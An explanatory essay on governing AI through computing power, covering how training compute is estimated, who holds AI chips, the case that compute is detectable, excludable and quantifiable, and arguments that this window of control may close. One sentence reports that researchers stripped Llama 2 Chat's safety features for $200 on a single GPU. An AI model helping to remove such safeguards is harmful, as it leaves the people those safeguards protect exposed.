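# Why computing power is unusually governable among the inputs to AI, and whether it will stay so

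## What compute is and how it is counted

Compute is the computing power that trains or runs AI systems, and the hardware that supplies it. It is one of three technical inputs to modern AI, along with data (the material a model learns from) and algorithms (the procedures by which it learns). Sastry, Heim and colleagues point out in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that people can easily share data, algorithms and finished models, whereas computing hardware is physical, so someone has to make and ship it. Governments already act on that difference. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and several governments impose legal requirements on models whose training took more than a set amount of compute (Epoch AI, *What you need to know about AI chips*). Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI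 development, produces much of the public data on compute.

Calling an input governable means that a government could learn who has it, affect who gets it and check how much of it they use. A government may have one of these abilities without the others. For example, customs records can show that a country imported a hundred thousand chips, but not what those chips are computing. The term also doesn't imply that a government should use these abilities. Sastry and colleagues think compute is a promising point of intervention, but warn that careless controls could threaten privacy and concentrate power.

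### From the chip to the data centre

An AI chip is a processor built for the arithmetic of neural networks. A neural network stores what it has learned in a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and running it consists mostly of multiplying and adding in bulk. AI chips can do far more of this work in parallel than ordinary processors can. Nvidia's AI chips are graphics processing units, or GPUs, a type of chip first developed to draw images on screens, and they can also do other kinds of parallel work. Grunewald and Phenicie explain in *How AI Chips Are Made* that Google's tensor processing unit, or TPU, is a more specialised chip designed for deep learning. Amazon designs the Trainium line and Huawei the Ascend line. The usual reference point is Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022 at about $34,000.

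A chip begins with a design firm such as Nvidia, whose engineers spend a year or more turning requirements into a physical layout. Nearly all the leading firms then send their layouts to one manufacturer, TSMC, which manufactures mostly in Taiwan. TSMC builds up the circuits in layers on silicon discs called wafers. It shines ultraviolet light through a patterned mask onto a light-sensitive coating, etches away what the pattern leaves exposed, and repeats these and related steps hundreds of times. The finest features need extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only ASML in the Netherlands makes. Three other firms, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, supply most of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of fast memory that feed data to the processor. TSMC then joins the processor and memory into a single unit, a step called packaging. Assemblers mount the finished chips on circuit boards, build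 the boards into servers and install the servers in racks.

Nvidia's NVL72, an AI rack that holds 72 GPUs, is a little over two metres tall and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a common rack in other data centres, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Fans cannot remove that much heat, so operators pump liquid through metal plates fixed to the chips. A cluster is a set of chips linked so that they can work on one task, and an AI data centre is the group of buildings that houses clusters along with their power supply and cooling. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) puts the leading systems of that year at more than 100,000 chips each. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, is planned to use about a gigawatt of power, roughly the average consumption of Seattle, and to cost $32 billion for construction and equipment.

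Developers use this hardware for training, which makes a model, and inference, which runs the finished model, as when a chatbot answers a question. In training, the developer passes an enormous amount of text or other data through the network in small pieces called tokens (in text, a word or part of one), and the chips gradually adjust the parameters to improve the network's predictions. A frontier training run, which produces a model among the most capable of its time, is a single job that occupies a large cluster for weeks or months. Inference consists of many much smaller jobs, which an operator can divide among many sites. The same chips can usually do either, so a count of chips isn't enough to tell whether their owner is using them for training or inference.

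### Two ways to count a training run

The unit for both counts is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single arithmetic operation such as an addition or multiplication. Total training compute is measured in FLOP, and chip speed in FLOP per second. The two are easy to confuse, partly because their common abbreviations (FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, FLOP/s) look so similar.

One method starts from the model:

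training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. Making a prediction takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how the parameter should change takes about four more. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, on 15.6 trillion tokens. The model has 405 billion parameters, so its training compute was about 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

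This formula is an approximation, and it fits best when every token passes through every parameter. In many recent models, which have a "mixture of experts" design, each token activates only some of the parameters, so only the active ones belong in the formula. The formula also leaves out the experiments and abandoned runs that came before the final training run. The larger difficulty for outsiders is that developers decide whether to disclose the two inputs. Meta published both for Llama 3.1, but outsiders cannot apply the formula to a model whose size is kept secret.

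The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × share of peak achieved × time

The third term is needed because no cluster runs at its rated speed. Chips sit idle while waiting for data from memory or other chips, and when a part fails the job may have to restart from a saved copy. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, illustrates the calculation. Epoch AI thinks it likely that OpenAI trained the model on 25,000 A100s, the Nvidia generation before the H100. Each A100 has a peak of about 3 × 10^14 FLOP per second, so together they could reach 7.5 × 10^18 FLOP per second. If they ran for 90 days at 40% of peak, both illustrative assumptions, they performed about 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

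The hardware formula can also be used in reverse, to estimate how many chips a run needs, which makes it useful for policy. Suppose a developer wants to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, using H100s that peak at 10^15 FLOP per second and achieve 40% of that. Each chip then delivers 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second, or about 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP over the 7.8 million seconds in 90 days. The run therefore needs about 32,000 chips. At the H100's release price they would cost around $1.1 billion, before any spending on servers, buildings or power.

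The number of chips needed depends on the assumptions. A developer willing to wait 180 days needs half as many. The number format matters as much. The H100's peak is roughly 10^15 FLOP per second for numbers stored in 16 bits, and Epoch AI's overview gives a rule of thumb that halving the precision about doubles the speed. A run at 8-bit precision and the same 40% of peak speed would therefore need only about 16,000 chips. Anyone who writes a rule in terms of chips or their speed has to state which number format it refers to.

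One advantage of the hardware method is that an outsider can use it without knowing anything about the model. Multiplying the number of chips at a site by their peak speed and the length of time they could have been running gives an upper limit on the compute of any run there.

Grunewald and Phenicie cite an Epoch AI analysis that attributes about 40% of the growth in training compute to larger numbers of chips, 33% to longer runs and 27% to faster chips. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six. As of September 2026, it listed Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. On the assumptions of the worked example, that is 160,000 H100s running for 90 days. Companies that disclose neither their models' size nor their hardware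 may have completed larger runs.

### The H100-equivalent

Chips differ so much in speed that simply counting them is misleading. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database, therefore converts chip counts into H100-equivalents by dividing a chip's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's and multiplying by the number of chips. The latest TPU in the database, the TPU v7, is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them amount to 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Amazon's Trainium2 is about two-thirds as fast as an H100, according to *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025). Epoch AI chose the H100 because it was the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, and 8-bit arithmetic because the major laboratories now use it widely in both training and inference.

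The H100-equivalent is based on chip specifications, but real performance can fall well short of these or depend on something else. About 1.5 million of Nvidia's H20s, which were designed to comply with American export rules for China, come to only 224,000 H100-equivalents. Yet ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* notes that the H20 is arguably better than the H100 for inference because of its memory. How closely any such measure tracks what AI systems can do is disputed, but no unit is better established for adding up the world's hardware.

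### How much there is, and who has it

By the end of 2025, the five largest designers of AI chips had shipped roughly 20 million of them. Their total in H100-equivalents, which ChinaTalk takes from Epoch AI, was also about 20 million, but only by coincidence, because slower chips offset faster ones. Both figures are estimates based on company accounts, analysts' reports and prices, and most of the 90% intervals in Epoch AI's database span a factor of about two. Chips also take time to install after they are sold. Epoch AI estimates that 16 million H100-equivalents were operating at the end of 2025 if installation takes one quarter, and 12 million if it takes two.

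Estimates of this stock's growth differ because they measure different things over different periods. The capacity that chip firms sell each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Epoch AI contrasts this with roughly sixfold growth in 2023, when the H100 arrived and demand surged after the release of ChatGPT, and sees hints of a further slowdown that are not statistically significant. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* gives an older estimate of 3.3 times a year. It measures total available capacity from 2022, so the 2023 surge raises the average. The newer rate is the better guide to present growth. It also agrees with Epoch AI's *AI chips*, which reports that the whole stock grew 2.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026.

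The additions are very large in absolute terms. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*, a chart of shipments in the last quarter of 2025, puts Nvidia at 2.96 million H100-equivalents, or 65.5% of the total for the five designers, which implies a total of about 4.5 million. Google's chips accounted for just under a million. Epoch AI estimates that shipments of Google's TPUs alone had reached 2 million H100-equivalents by the third quarter of 2026. It also finds that the record for the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, when a Google site held it with about 80,000 H100-equivalents.

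Most of this hardware goes to the United States. Using customs records and data on domestic production, Epoch AI estimates that since 2022 the country has received 72% of the world's AI compute and China about 10%, including the chips China makes itself. *America's Stunning AI Advantage*, a Banyan Hill investment newsletter that reproduces the yearly figures, puts the American share at 60% to 63% from 2022 to 2024, about 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026. A government that counted chips instead of computing power would put China's share at 18%, nearly twice as high, because so many of China's chips are slower models.

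Ownership is also concentrated. Five American technology companies, the "hyperscalers" Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. But OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, rent nearly all of the compute they use, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts rented chips under the cloud company that owns them. Epoch AI roughly estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20% to 30% of the compute in operation at the end of 2025.

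The same distinction complicates estimates of China's share, because Chinese firms rent computing power in other countries and a count of the hardware in China misses it. ChinaTalk added up legal imports, smuggled chips, domestic production and rented capacity, and got 2.8 million H100-equivalents, about 14% of the world total it used, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. More than a third of that was capacity abroad. A later estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, is 4.6 million for 2026, as reported in ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. The rented part is the least certain. When ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud providers what percentage of their compute serves companies headquartered in China, none would answer.

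## The view that compute is the most governable input

Outsiders can roughly estimate China's share of the world's compute, but nobody could do the same for algorithms. In February 2024 Sastry and colleagues, nineteen researchers from universities, research institutes and OpenAI, argued more generally that compute is the input to AI that governments can most readily regulate. They attributed this to four properties that the other inputs lack: detectability, excludability, quantifiability and supply chain concentration.

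Sastry and colleagues focus on inputs because finished models are hard to police. A single copy of a large model may need only a few dozen chips, so a regulator has little chance of finding every computer that runs one. If a developer publishes a model or thieves steal it, the developer can't recall the copies. Some harms also require very little use. If someone designs a dangerous pathogen with a model's help, the design can spread even if few people ever used the model. Sastry and colleagues expect governments to regulate the use of AI too, but they conclude that rules on use cannot protect against the most severe risks without rules on development, and that tracking compute is probably the most feasible way to monitor development.

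### The four properties

Detectability is how easily outsiders can notice that large amounts of compute exist or are in use. Compute is easy to detect because the equipment is so large. The paper gives the example of a 20,000-H100 system announced by Amazon's cloud division. A server with eight H100s draws 10.2 kilowatts, so the whole system needs more than 25 megawatts, not counting networking, storage or cooling. The building that houses such a system can cover several football fields and cost up to several billion dollars, and its owner has to obtain permits and an allocation of power. The paper cites an estimate that only about 140 data centres of the 100-megawatt class existed in 2023, few enough for an agency to check individually. The largest sites have grown a great deal since then. OpenAI's planned Abilene site would draw a gigawatt, about forty times as much as the Amazon system.

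Outsiders, though, notice only a building. Most data centres also run ordinary computing, and finding one isn't enough for a government to know which models, if any, customers are training there. The paper also acknowledges that an owner could put a site underground or inside another industrial facility, although its authors knew of no AI supercomputer hidden underground.

Excludability is the degree to which someone can keep a particular actor from having or using compute. To use a chip, a developer must either possess it or rent time on it from a company that does. Whoever holds the chip controls who can use it and can even unplug it. A hacker who breaks into a cluster loses access once the operator notices and shuts them out. Excludability is easier to maintain when a good is also rival, meaning that one party's use of it prevents another's use at the same time. A chip can be in only one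 place, and the capacity it spends on one job is unavailable for others. By contrast, anyone who has a dataset, a published method or a set of model weights (the trained values of a model's parameters) can easily copy it and still keep the original.

This contrast explains much of how the paper grades the inputs. It rates compute high on all four properties. It rates data and algorithms low for detectability, and medium for excludability because an owner can keep them private but loses control of them once they are published. Its historical example is the RSA encryption method, which the US government tried and failed to restrict in the 1970s. The grades are judgements, and the paper gives no measurement scale for them.

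Quantifiability is how well people can measure, report and check compute. Chips come in whole units, and each type has known specifications: its operations per second, its memory, and the speed at which it exchanges data with that memory and with other chips. A reported chip count can also be checked against the site's power and cooling. If an owner reports 5,000 H100s at a site equipped for 20,000, the difference needs explaining. The skill of researchers, another input to AI, has no comparable unit, so the paper rates talent low on this property.

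A regulator can count the hardware in a cluster, which shows what the cluster could train, or the operations used to train a particular model, which most legal thresholds refer to. Sastry and colleagues note that methods for counting a model's operations were not yet fully standardised. Heim (2024) discusses the use of such counts in regulation in *(Training) Compute Thresholds*, which he describes as a summary of his current view that is "not meant to be authoritative".

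Supply chain concentration means that AI chip production depends on very few firms at several steps. Besides ASML, which has a monopoly on EUV machines, these firms include TSMC, which in 2020 had about 90% of the market for contract manufacturing of advanced chips, with Samsung holding the rest, and Nvidia, which had more than 90% of the market for data-centre GPUs. With Google's and Amazon's own chips included, Nvidia's share was about two-thirds at the end of 2025. The argument also depends on supply being inelastic, because concentration would be of little help if new firms could enter quickly. EUV machines, for instance, took decades and billions of dollars to develop. A government with the cooperation of a handful of firms can therefore affect nearly all the supply, and can expect to do so for some time.

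Rules on AI chips could also leave most computing unaffected, since they needn't apply to phones, laptops or cars. The authors estimate that data-centre AI chips made up less than 1% of high-end chips produced in 2022, and about one in 400,000 chips of all kinds.

### What is physical and what could change

Some of this is true because compute is a physical good, and would be true in any market. The rest reflects the AI industry of the mid-2020s and how it trains models. For example, developers put their chips together in large clusters because the chips must exchange data constantly during training, which is less efficient over longer distances. Each of the first three properties has a physical basis that the market and training methods reinforce.

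| Property | True of any physical chip | True of today's market | True of today's methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | It takes up space, draws power and gives off heat | Large owners build large sites | Developers train on many chips in one place |
| Excludability | Its capacity is finite, and its holder can cut others off | A few makers and cloud companies can refuse a customer | A frontier run takes more chips than a barred buyer can easily collect |
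| Quantifiability | It is a whole unit with a known peak speed | A few firms' records cover most sales | A single large job leaves a total that its operator can report |
| Supply chain concentration | Nothing | A few firms dominate several steps | Developers want the most advanced chips, which very few firms can make |

Compute's physical nature makes it more governable than data and algorithms, but not unusually governable among physical goods. Firearms are physical and countable too, and governments still lose track of them. The case for compute also depends on the chip market and training methods staying roughly as they are. If fifty firms in thirty countries made AI chips, and developers could train frontier models across hundreds of small sites, every chip would still be rival, countable and in need of power. But nobody would have a list of the chips, a buyer refused by one firm would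 go to another, and a site drawing a few hundred kilowatts would look much like any other business. Sastry and colleagues describe the market's concentration as an empirical matter that could change and affect governability.

### How the properties depend on one another

The paper describes concentration as a key factor behind the other three properties, and its proposal for an international registry of AI chips shows why. Manufacturers would give each chip an identifier that is hard to remove. Manufacturers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer to a ledger, and auditors would check the ledger for missing chips.

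If the makers reported a total of one million H100s and inspectors found 970,000, the inspectors would know that 30,000 were missing. On the assumptions used earlier, that is nearly enough for a training run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. The inspectors could detect the gap only because there are few makers, so their records provide a complete count. If dozens of unregistered factories were also selling AI chips, inspectors who found 970,000 could not tell how many remained. A complete count also helps with exclusion, because auditors can trace a missing chip to its last registered owner and hold that owner liable.

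According to the paper, a secret factory for chips near the state of the art would be hard to build. The paper suggests that a government worried about unreported output from known factories could put instruments on the manufacturing equipment or look for undeclared purchases of materials. When the paper was written, it was still unclear how to attach an identifier to a chip cheaply without harming the chip.

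*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that governments can be confident that no covert, dangerous development is under way if they have accounted for nearly all AI chips and verified that those chips are doing something else. "Nearly all" is a demanding standard, because roughly 20 million H100-equivalents had been shipped by the end of 2025. Leaving 1% of them unaccounted for would mean 200,000 missing, more than the 160,000 that could have completed the largest known training run in 90 days.

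A government that relies heavily on excludability may also hasten the end of the concentration that makes it practical. A country that can't buy chips has a stronger reason to build its own supply chain, and if it succeeds, the existing makers can no longer keep chips from it or provide a complete count. Sastry and colleagues call this decoupling, and expect it to be very difficult but possible over time. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) likewise warns that domestic production could remove the opportunity for control through the central supply chain.

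A registry is one of about a dozen measures the paper sketches. It groups them by purpose: seeing who is developing AI, changing who has the means to do so, and enforcing rules. For the first purpose, cloud companies could identify customers who rent very large amounts of compute and report them to a regulator. For the second, governments could give extra compute to researchers working on defences against cyberattacks or disease. For the third, chips could have fast connections to only a limited number of other chips, so that nobody could link them into a frontier cluster, though no such chips existed in 2024. Another option for enforcement is a system in which several parties must approve a large training run before it starts. The paper presents many of the measures as exploratory, and its authors say they disagree about which, if any, would be desirable.

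### The fifth premise

Advanced AI's need for a great deal of compute belongs on the list of properties that make compute governable, because the other properties would lose most of their practical value without it. Sastry and colleagues defend the claim that this need exists, but separately from their list of four properties. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* includes it in the list, alongside the points about detecting and counting chips and the concentrated supply chain.

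The paper first supports the premise with evidence of what developers do. The compute used to train notable models grew by a factor of 350 million over thirteen years, doubling about every six months. The computation a dollar buys doubled only every two to two and a half years, a factor of about 40 to 90 over the same period. Developers made up the difference mainly by spending far more money on ever-larger clusters, and the paper infers that this spending has been worthwhile. It cites scaling laws, the finding that a model's errors on its training task fall smoothly and predictably as compute, data and model size increase. It also notes that these laws are less reliable for predicting when a model will acquire a particular skill.

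Compute is harder to govern when a training run needs less of it. On the earlier assumptions, a run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days takes about 32,000 H100s, whose servers draw about 41 megawatts. A run of 10^23 FLOP in the same time takes 32 chips, in four servers that draw about 41 kilowatts. Those 32 chips are as physical, rival and countable as any others, and TSMC may well have made them. But an electricity company would have no reason to notice them, and a barred buyer could obtain 32 chips much more easily than 32,000. That much compute can be enough to train a capable system. AlphaFold 2, the Google DeepMind model that predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10^23 operations to train.

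The premise therefore has to hold for the specific capabilities a government wants to control. Even if the largest model of the day needs a huge cluster, the premise fails if a developer can produce the dangerous capability with a small one.

### What the authors concede

Sastry and colleagues write that compute governance works better when a given capability takes a lot of compute, when compute is expensive, and when using a lot of it requires a large data centre. They say that long-run trends are slowly weakening all three conditions. Better algorithms reduce the operations needed for a given result, better chips reduce the price of each operation, and better communication between chips could let a developer split one run across several smaller sites. In 2024 they did not know how far these trends would go.

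*To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) explains that how much greater efficiency weakens compute governance depends on which models a government is worried about. Greater efficiency puts any fixed level of capability, such as that of GPT-4, within reach of more developers. But the largest developers benefit from the same efficiency and have far more chips. As long as extra compute keeps producing better models, the most capable ones will probably come from a few companies that a government can still regulate through compute. The argument for governing compute is therefore much stronger for risks that first appear in the most capable models than for dangers posed by any model above a fixed level of capability. For dangers of the second kind, Sastry and colleagues suggest that controls may affect when a capability spreads and to whom, and that society would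 have to use the time before it spreads to prepare.

Some dangers may arise without a large cluster. They include small specialised models, mainly biological ones, and changes that people make to a model after training. Researchers removed the safety features of Llama 2 Chat, whose weights Meta had made public, for $200 with a single GPU. Meta had needed a cluster to train the model, but compute controls offered no practical way to stop such modifications.

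Published weights are also the weakest point in the comparison of compute with uranium, because a person who downloads a model's weights can skip the training run, whereas a person who obtains a bomb design still needs the uranium. The comparison otherwise supports the view that compute is governable. Both are physical inputs that are hard to produce, and governments have kept account of nuclear material for decades. Some steps in chip production have only one manufacturer, while each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group oversees has between 6 and 59. However, chips do not give off radiation, so border officials can't detect them as they detect nuclear material.

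"Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence" recommends controlling only industrial-scale AI computing, to protect privacy and avoid concentrating power. Exempting consumer hardware leaves a further gap. The paper acknowledges that no basic technical barrier prevents training a model on many linked gaming GPUs, though with some loss of performance. As chips and algorithms improve, the exempt hardware will be able to do more, including things that a government may consider dangerous. The paper proposes using the larger, regulated clusters to develop defences first. That is reasonable if defences exist and governments act in time, but it means that controlling compute is not enough on its own.

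OpenAI's part in the paper raises a different worry, since rules on compute could favour companies that already have a lot of it. In *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary of the paper, Heim, Anderljung and colleagues call such suspicion "healthy" and invite readers to test the arguments. The physical claims are easy to check independently, but a developer's interests would matter most in choosing which policies to base on them.

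Heim's later work gives more weight to a country's total compute. In *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap*, a RAND commentary from spring 2025, he predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones within months, but argued that the United States would keep its advantage because it owned far more AI chips, and more advanced ones. This only partly fits the original argument. If a rival can produce a comparable model with fewer chips, withholding chips has not kept the capability from it, though it may still limit how widely the rival can use that model and how many others it can develop.

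Later writers on AI policy still largely accept that compute has the four properties, but they have begun to question what governments can do with them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still describes compute as detectable, excludable and quantifiable in ways that training data and model capabilities are not. But it also finds that the main policies relying on hardware or compute controls assume, without demonstrating, that the necessary technical measures will work.

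## The view that compute is governable now but will not stay so

Sastry and colleagues listed the gradual weakening of compute governance as one of its limitations. This weakening is the main subject of Barnett (2026). *The Closing Window* argues that governments can still restrain AI development through compute but could lose this ability, in some ways permanently, and should start preparing now.

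Peter Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects AI smarter than people to cause human extinction by default. MIRI writes that "the only reasonable response is to stop AI development altogether" until researchers know how to make such systems safe. In his paper, Barnett asks only that governments keep the option of restricting development in case they later find the risks unacceptable, which someone who thinks extinction unlikely could also want. He adds that slowing or steering development would take much the same infrastructure as halting it.

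### The restrictions governments would need to impose

Barnett bases his analysis on a draft treaty he wrote with three colleagues at MIRI, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. The coalition would also track new chips and restrict research that makes AI more capable or training more efficient. Training Llama 3.1 405B took about 38 times as much compute as the treaty would allow, and Grok 4 took about 500 times as much.

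The limit on unmonitored clusters backs up the limit on training. On the assumptions used earlier, 16 H100s deliver about 6.4 × 10^15 useful FLOP per second, so their owner would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP. But if better algorithms cut the compute needed for the same result to a tenth, the owner could train an equally capable model in six months. The coalition would then have to lower both limits and inspect many more places. If algorithms keep improving, Barnett expects compute governance to become infeasible at some point, for example if a single consumer GPU were enough to train a dangerous model.

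### Fifteen ways to lose the ability

Barnett describes 15 developments, which he calls pathways, and grades each by how hard it would be to reverse. He puts them in four groups.

| Group | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Someone defeats the monitoring of chips | Governments can't track existing chips; they can't track new production | |
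| Training thresholds | | Developers train across many small sites; restrictions on research fail | Algorithms keep improving; new methods or heavier inference make thresholds ineffective |
| Dangerous models | | | Someone trains one; someone releases one; someone releases one that can operate autonomously |
| Politics | AI companies gain influence; states refuse inspection; deterrence is too weak | Society comes to depend on AI; geopolitical changes make agreement harder | |

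If a state learned to fool the monitoring on its chips, its rivals could demand to see everything the chips were running. As a last resort, the state could switch the chips off and let foreign inspectors confirm that they were off. It would give up the chips' economic value, but the other governments could trust the arrangement again.

Governments can also replace abandoned reporting rules. Under President Biden, the US government proposed a rule requiring developers of the most advanced systems to report their safety tests and security measures. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) reports that the government dropped the rule after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it. California and New York have since passed laws that make developers publish their safety policies. These laws provide only part of the information the federal rule would have, but a later government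 could still require the rest.

A government has no comparable remedy once a more efficient training method or a model's weights are public, since it can't recall the copies. Barnett says the weights of the top open models take up around one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive.

Unpublished weights are a problem too. During training, developers run many copies of a model on different chips and save its state repeatedly. Even if a government ordered the developer to delete every copy and the developer complied, neither could prove to a rival state that none remained. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem.

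A failure that governments can repair may lead to one they can't. Barnett lists eight pathways that could directly cause someone to train a dangerous model, and grades only two as almost impossible to reverse. Inspectors might restore a broken monitoring system within a year, for instance, but a developer could have trained such a model in the meantime.

The grades are Barnett's judgements, and some are debatable. He grades losing track of existing chips as difficult to reverse, yet writes that widespread proliferation of hardware might be effectively irreversible. How long the damage would last depends partly on how soon old chips become too slow to matter.

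### Why training is easier to restrain than use

The three pathways involving dangerous models get the worst grade because, as Barnett writes, a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The roughly 20 million H100-equivalents shipped by the end of 2025 could form at most 2,000 clusters of 10,000, but 2.5 million sets of eight. A government has to watch the large clusters to stop anyone from training a frontier model, but it may have to watch every small set to stop anyone from running a model that already exists.

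Sixteen H100s, the draft treaty's limit, have about 1.3 terabytes of memory in total, enough to hold a one-terabyte model. Their owner would need five years to complete a banned training run, but could use a model someone else had trained as soon as it was downloaded. Barnett therefore thinks governments must act before anyone trains a dangerous model. After that, they would have to supervise even small clusters and check either what each was being used for or which models it was running.

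He defines a dangerous model broadly, as any model that could cause a catastrophe, substantially help to develop one that could, or be modified to do either. A model that automates AI research would qualify, since people could use it to find more efficient training methods without doing a large training run themselves. The period in which control is relatively easy may therefore end well before any AI system can cause a catastrophe directly.

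Barnett assumes that no existing system meets this definition, which is hard to establish. Winter and Bullock cite reporting that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities, and they think releasing a similar model without warning might have caused significant harm. Such harm may fall short of catastrophic, but if a model like this does meet the definition, governments have already lost the easier option for at least one model.

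Work outside MIRI also supports the asymmetry. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) examined 20 ways to monitor, verify or enforce rules on inference at commercial providers. Fifteen use technology already in production at major providers, but none is adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. These ratings are one researcher's judgements, although a second rater checked seven of them and agreed exactly on five. The gap between training and use may also be widening. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) reports that costs have fallen most for running trained models, while the infrastructure for advanced training continues to concentrate.

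The gap would narrow if the most capable systems needed much more compute per use. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, considers a future in which developers improve their systems mainly by using more compute on each task. If every task took 100 times as much compute, the same chips could run only 1% as many copies, and stolen weights would be of little use to a thief with eight chips. Barnett accepts that dangerous uses requiring so much compute might be feasible only on large clusters that governments already monitor.

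However, the same change would weaken limits on training. Ord's rule of thumb is that multiplying inference compute by ten helps about as much as multiplying training compute by five (10^0.7). A model trained with 10^24 FLOP, which the draft treaty would permit, might then match one trained with about 10^27 if its user spent 10,000 times the usual compute on a task. Ord notes that many techniques stop yielding improvements long before that point. He was also writing when reports suggested that developers were gaining little from larger training runs. Total training compute has kept growing since, and Grok 4 used roughly 20 times the amount estimated for GPT-4, so the shift to inference is far from complete.

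### Whether governments should act early

Barnett argues that governments should act soon because they may lose this ability. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or what a model will be able to do until its developer trains it, so governments might pass a point of no return without realising it until later. He recommends steps well short of a halt. Governments would locate existing chips, require new ones to report their location, and limit direct sales to small buyers in favour of cloud access. They would also restrict exports of chipmaking equipment, fund research on monitoring, require developers to report what their models can do, and begin exchanging information with rivals. He describes the costs as relatively small.

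Verification technology takes time to develop, which is another reason to start early. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also from MIRI, most methods need years of research before anyone can use them. One of the quicker options, a secure processor that inspectors could attach to existing chips to check what the chips are doing, would probably take less than two years to design and test. A government that waited for clear evidence of danger might then have no reliable way to enforce restrictions.

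How much a delay matters depends on how fast the ability to govern compute is disappearing. Suppose a monitoring system takes three years to build, and each year brings a 10% chance of a loss that would make it useless. A government that starts today has a 73% chance of finishing in time, compared with 59% for one that waits two years. If the annual chance is only 1%, the figures are 97% and 95%, so waiting to learn more makes little difference. If it is 50%, they are about 13% and 3%, and the government will probably fail either way. These rates are invented, but nobody has a reliable estimate of the real one. The ability could last for decades or already be gone, so uncertainty about when it will end doesn't by itself justify acting early. Barnett's recommendation also depends on whether the risk of loss in the next few years is substantial and whether the proposed measures are effective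 enough to justify their cost.

Winter and Bullock, who work at the Institute for Law & AI, also want governments to keep their options open, but they oppose early restrictions. They argue that regulators are bad at predicting technology, that rules are hard to change, and that research would continue in authoritarian states. One of their examples is SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. It would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run had apparently cost less than $6 million.

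Winter and Bullock would instead spend heavily on expertise, testing and access to information. These priorities overlap with Barnett's reporting proposals, which would be cheap. Winter and Bullock say the abandoned federal rule would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. Barnett does not estimate the cost of his more intrusive measures, such as location tracking on every new AI chip. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the full treaty would mean forgoing some benefits of AI, giving up the American lead, risking leaks of sensitive information, and imposing costs on industry and financial markets. Governments would face most of these consequences only if they used the option, but companies and investors might react to the possibility much earlier.

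Early action to keep compute governable could also speed up the loss of control. Barnett warns that states expecting a ban might stockpile chips before it takes effect. Refusing to sell a country chipmaking equipment may speed up decoupling and make that country less willing to open its data centres to inspection. Barnett recommends both export controls on this equipment and closer diplomacy with China, but does not discuss whether the controls would make the diplomacy harder.

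His cheaper proposals also do little about several of the losses he considers permanent. Knowing where every chip is would not stop researchers from publishing better algorithms. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) suggests that only very tight limits on compute would dramatically slow algorithmic progress, and such limits would be expensive. Tracking chips would mainly help a government stop a dangerous training run soon after deciding to. That is a good reason to track them, but the government would have to recognise the danger before the run finished, and Barnett doubts that the signs would be clear.

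Another objection is that governments never had the ability Barnett wants to preserve. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) responds to Anthropic's statement that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. It argues that the major powers wouldn't trust one another enough to stop, wouldn't open their hardware to inspection, and couldn't force a powerful state to comply even if they caught it cheating. If so, better verification may not make a pause possible, because the obstacle would be getting states to commit to one and keep to it.

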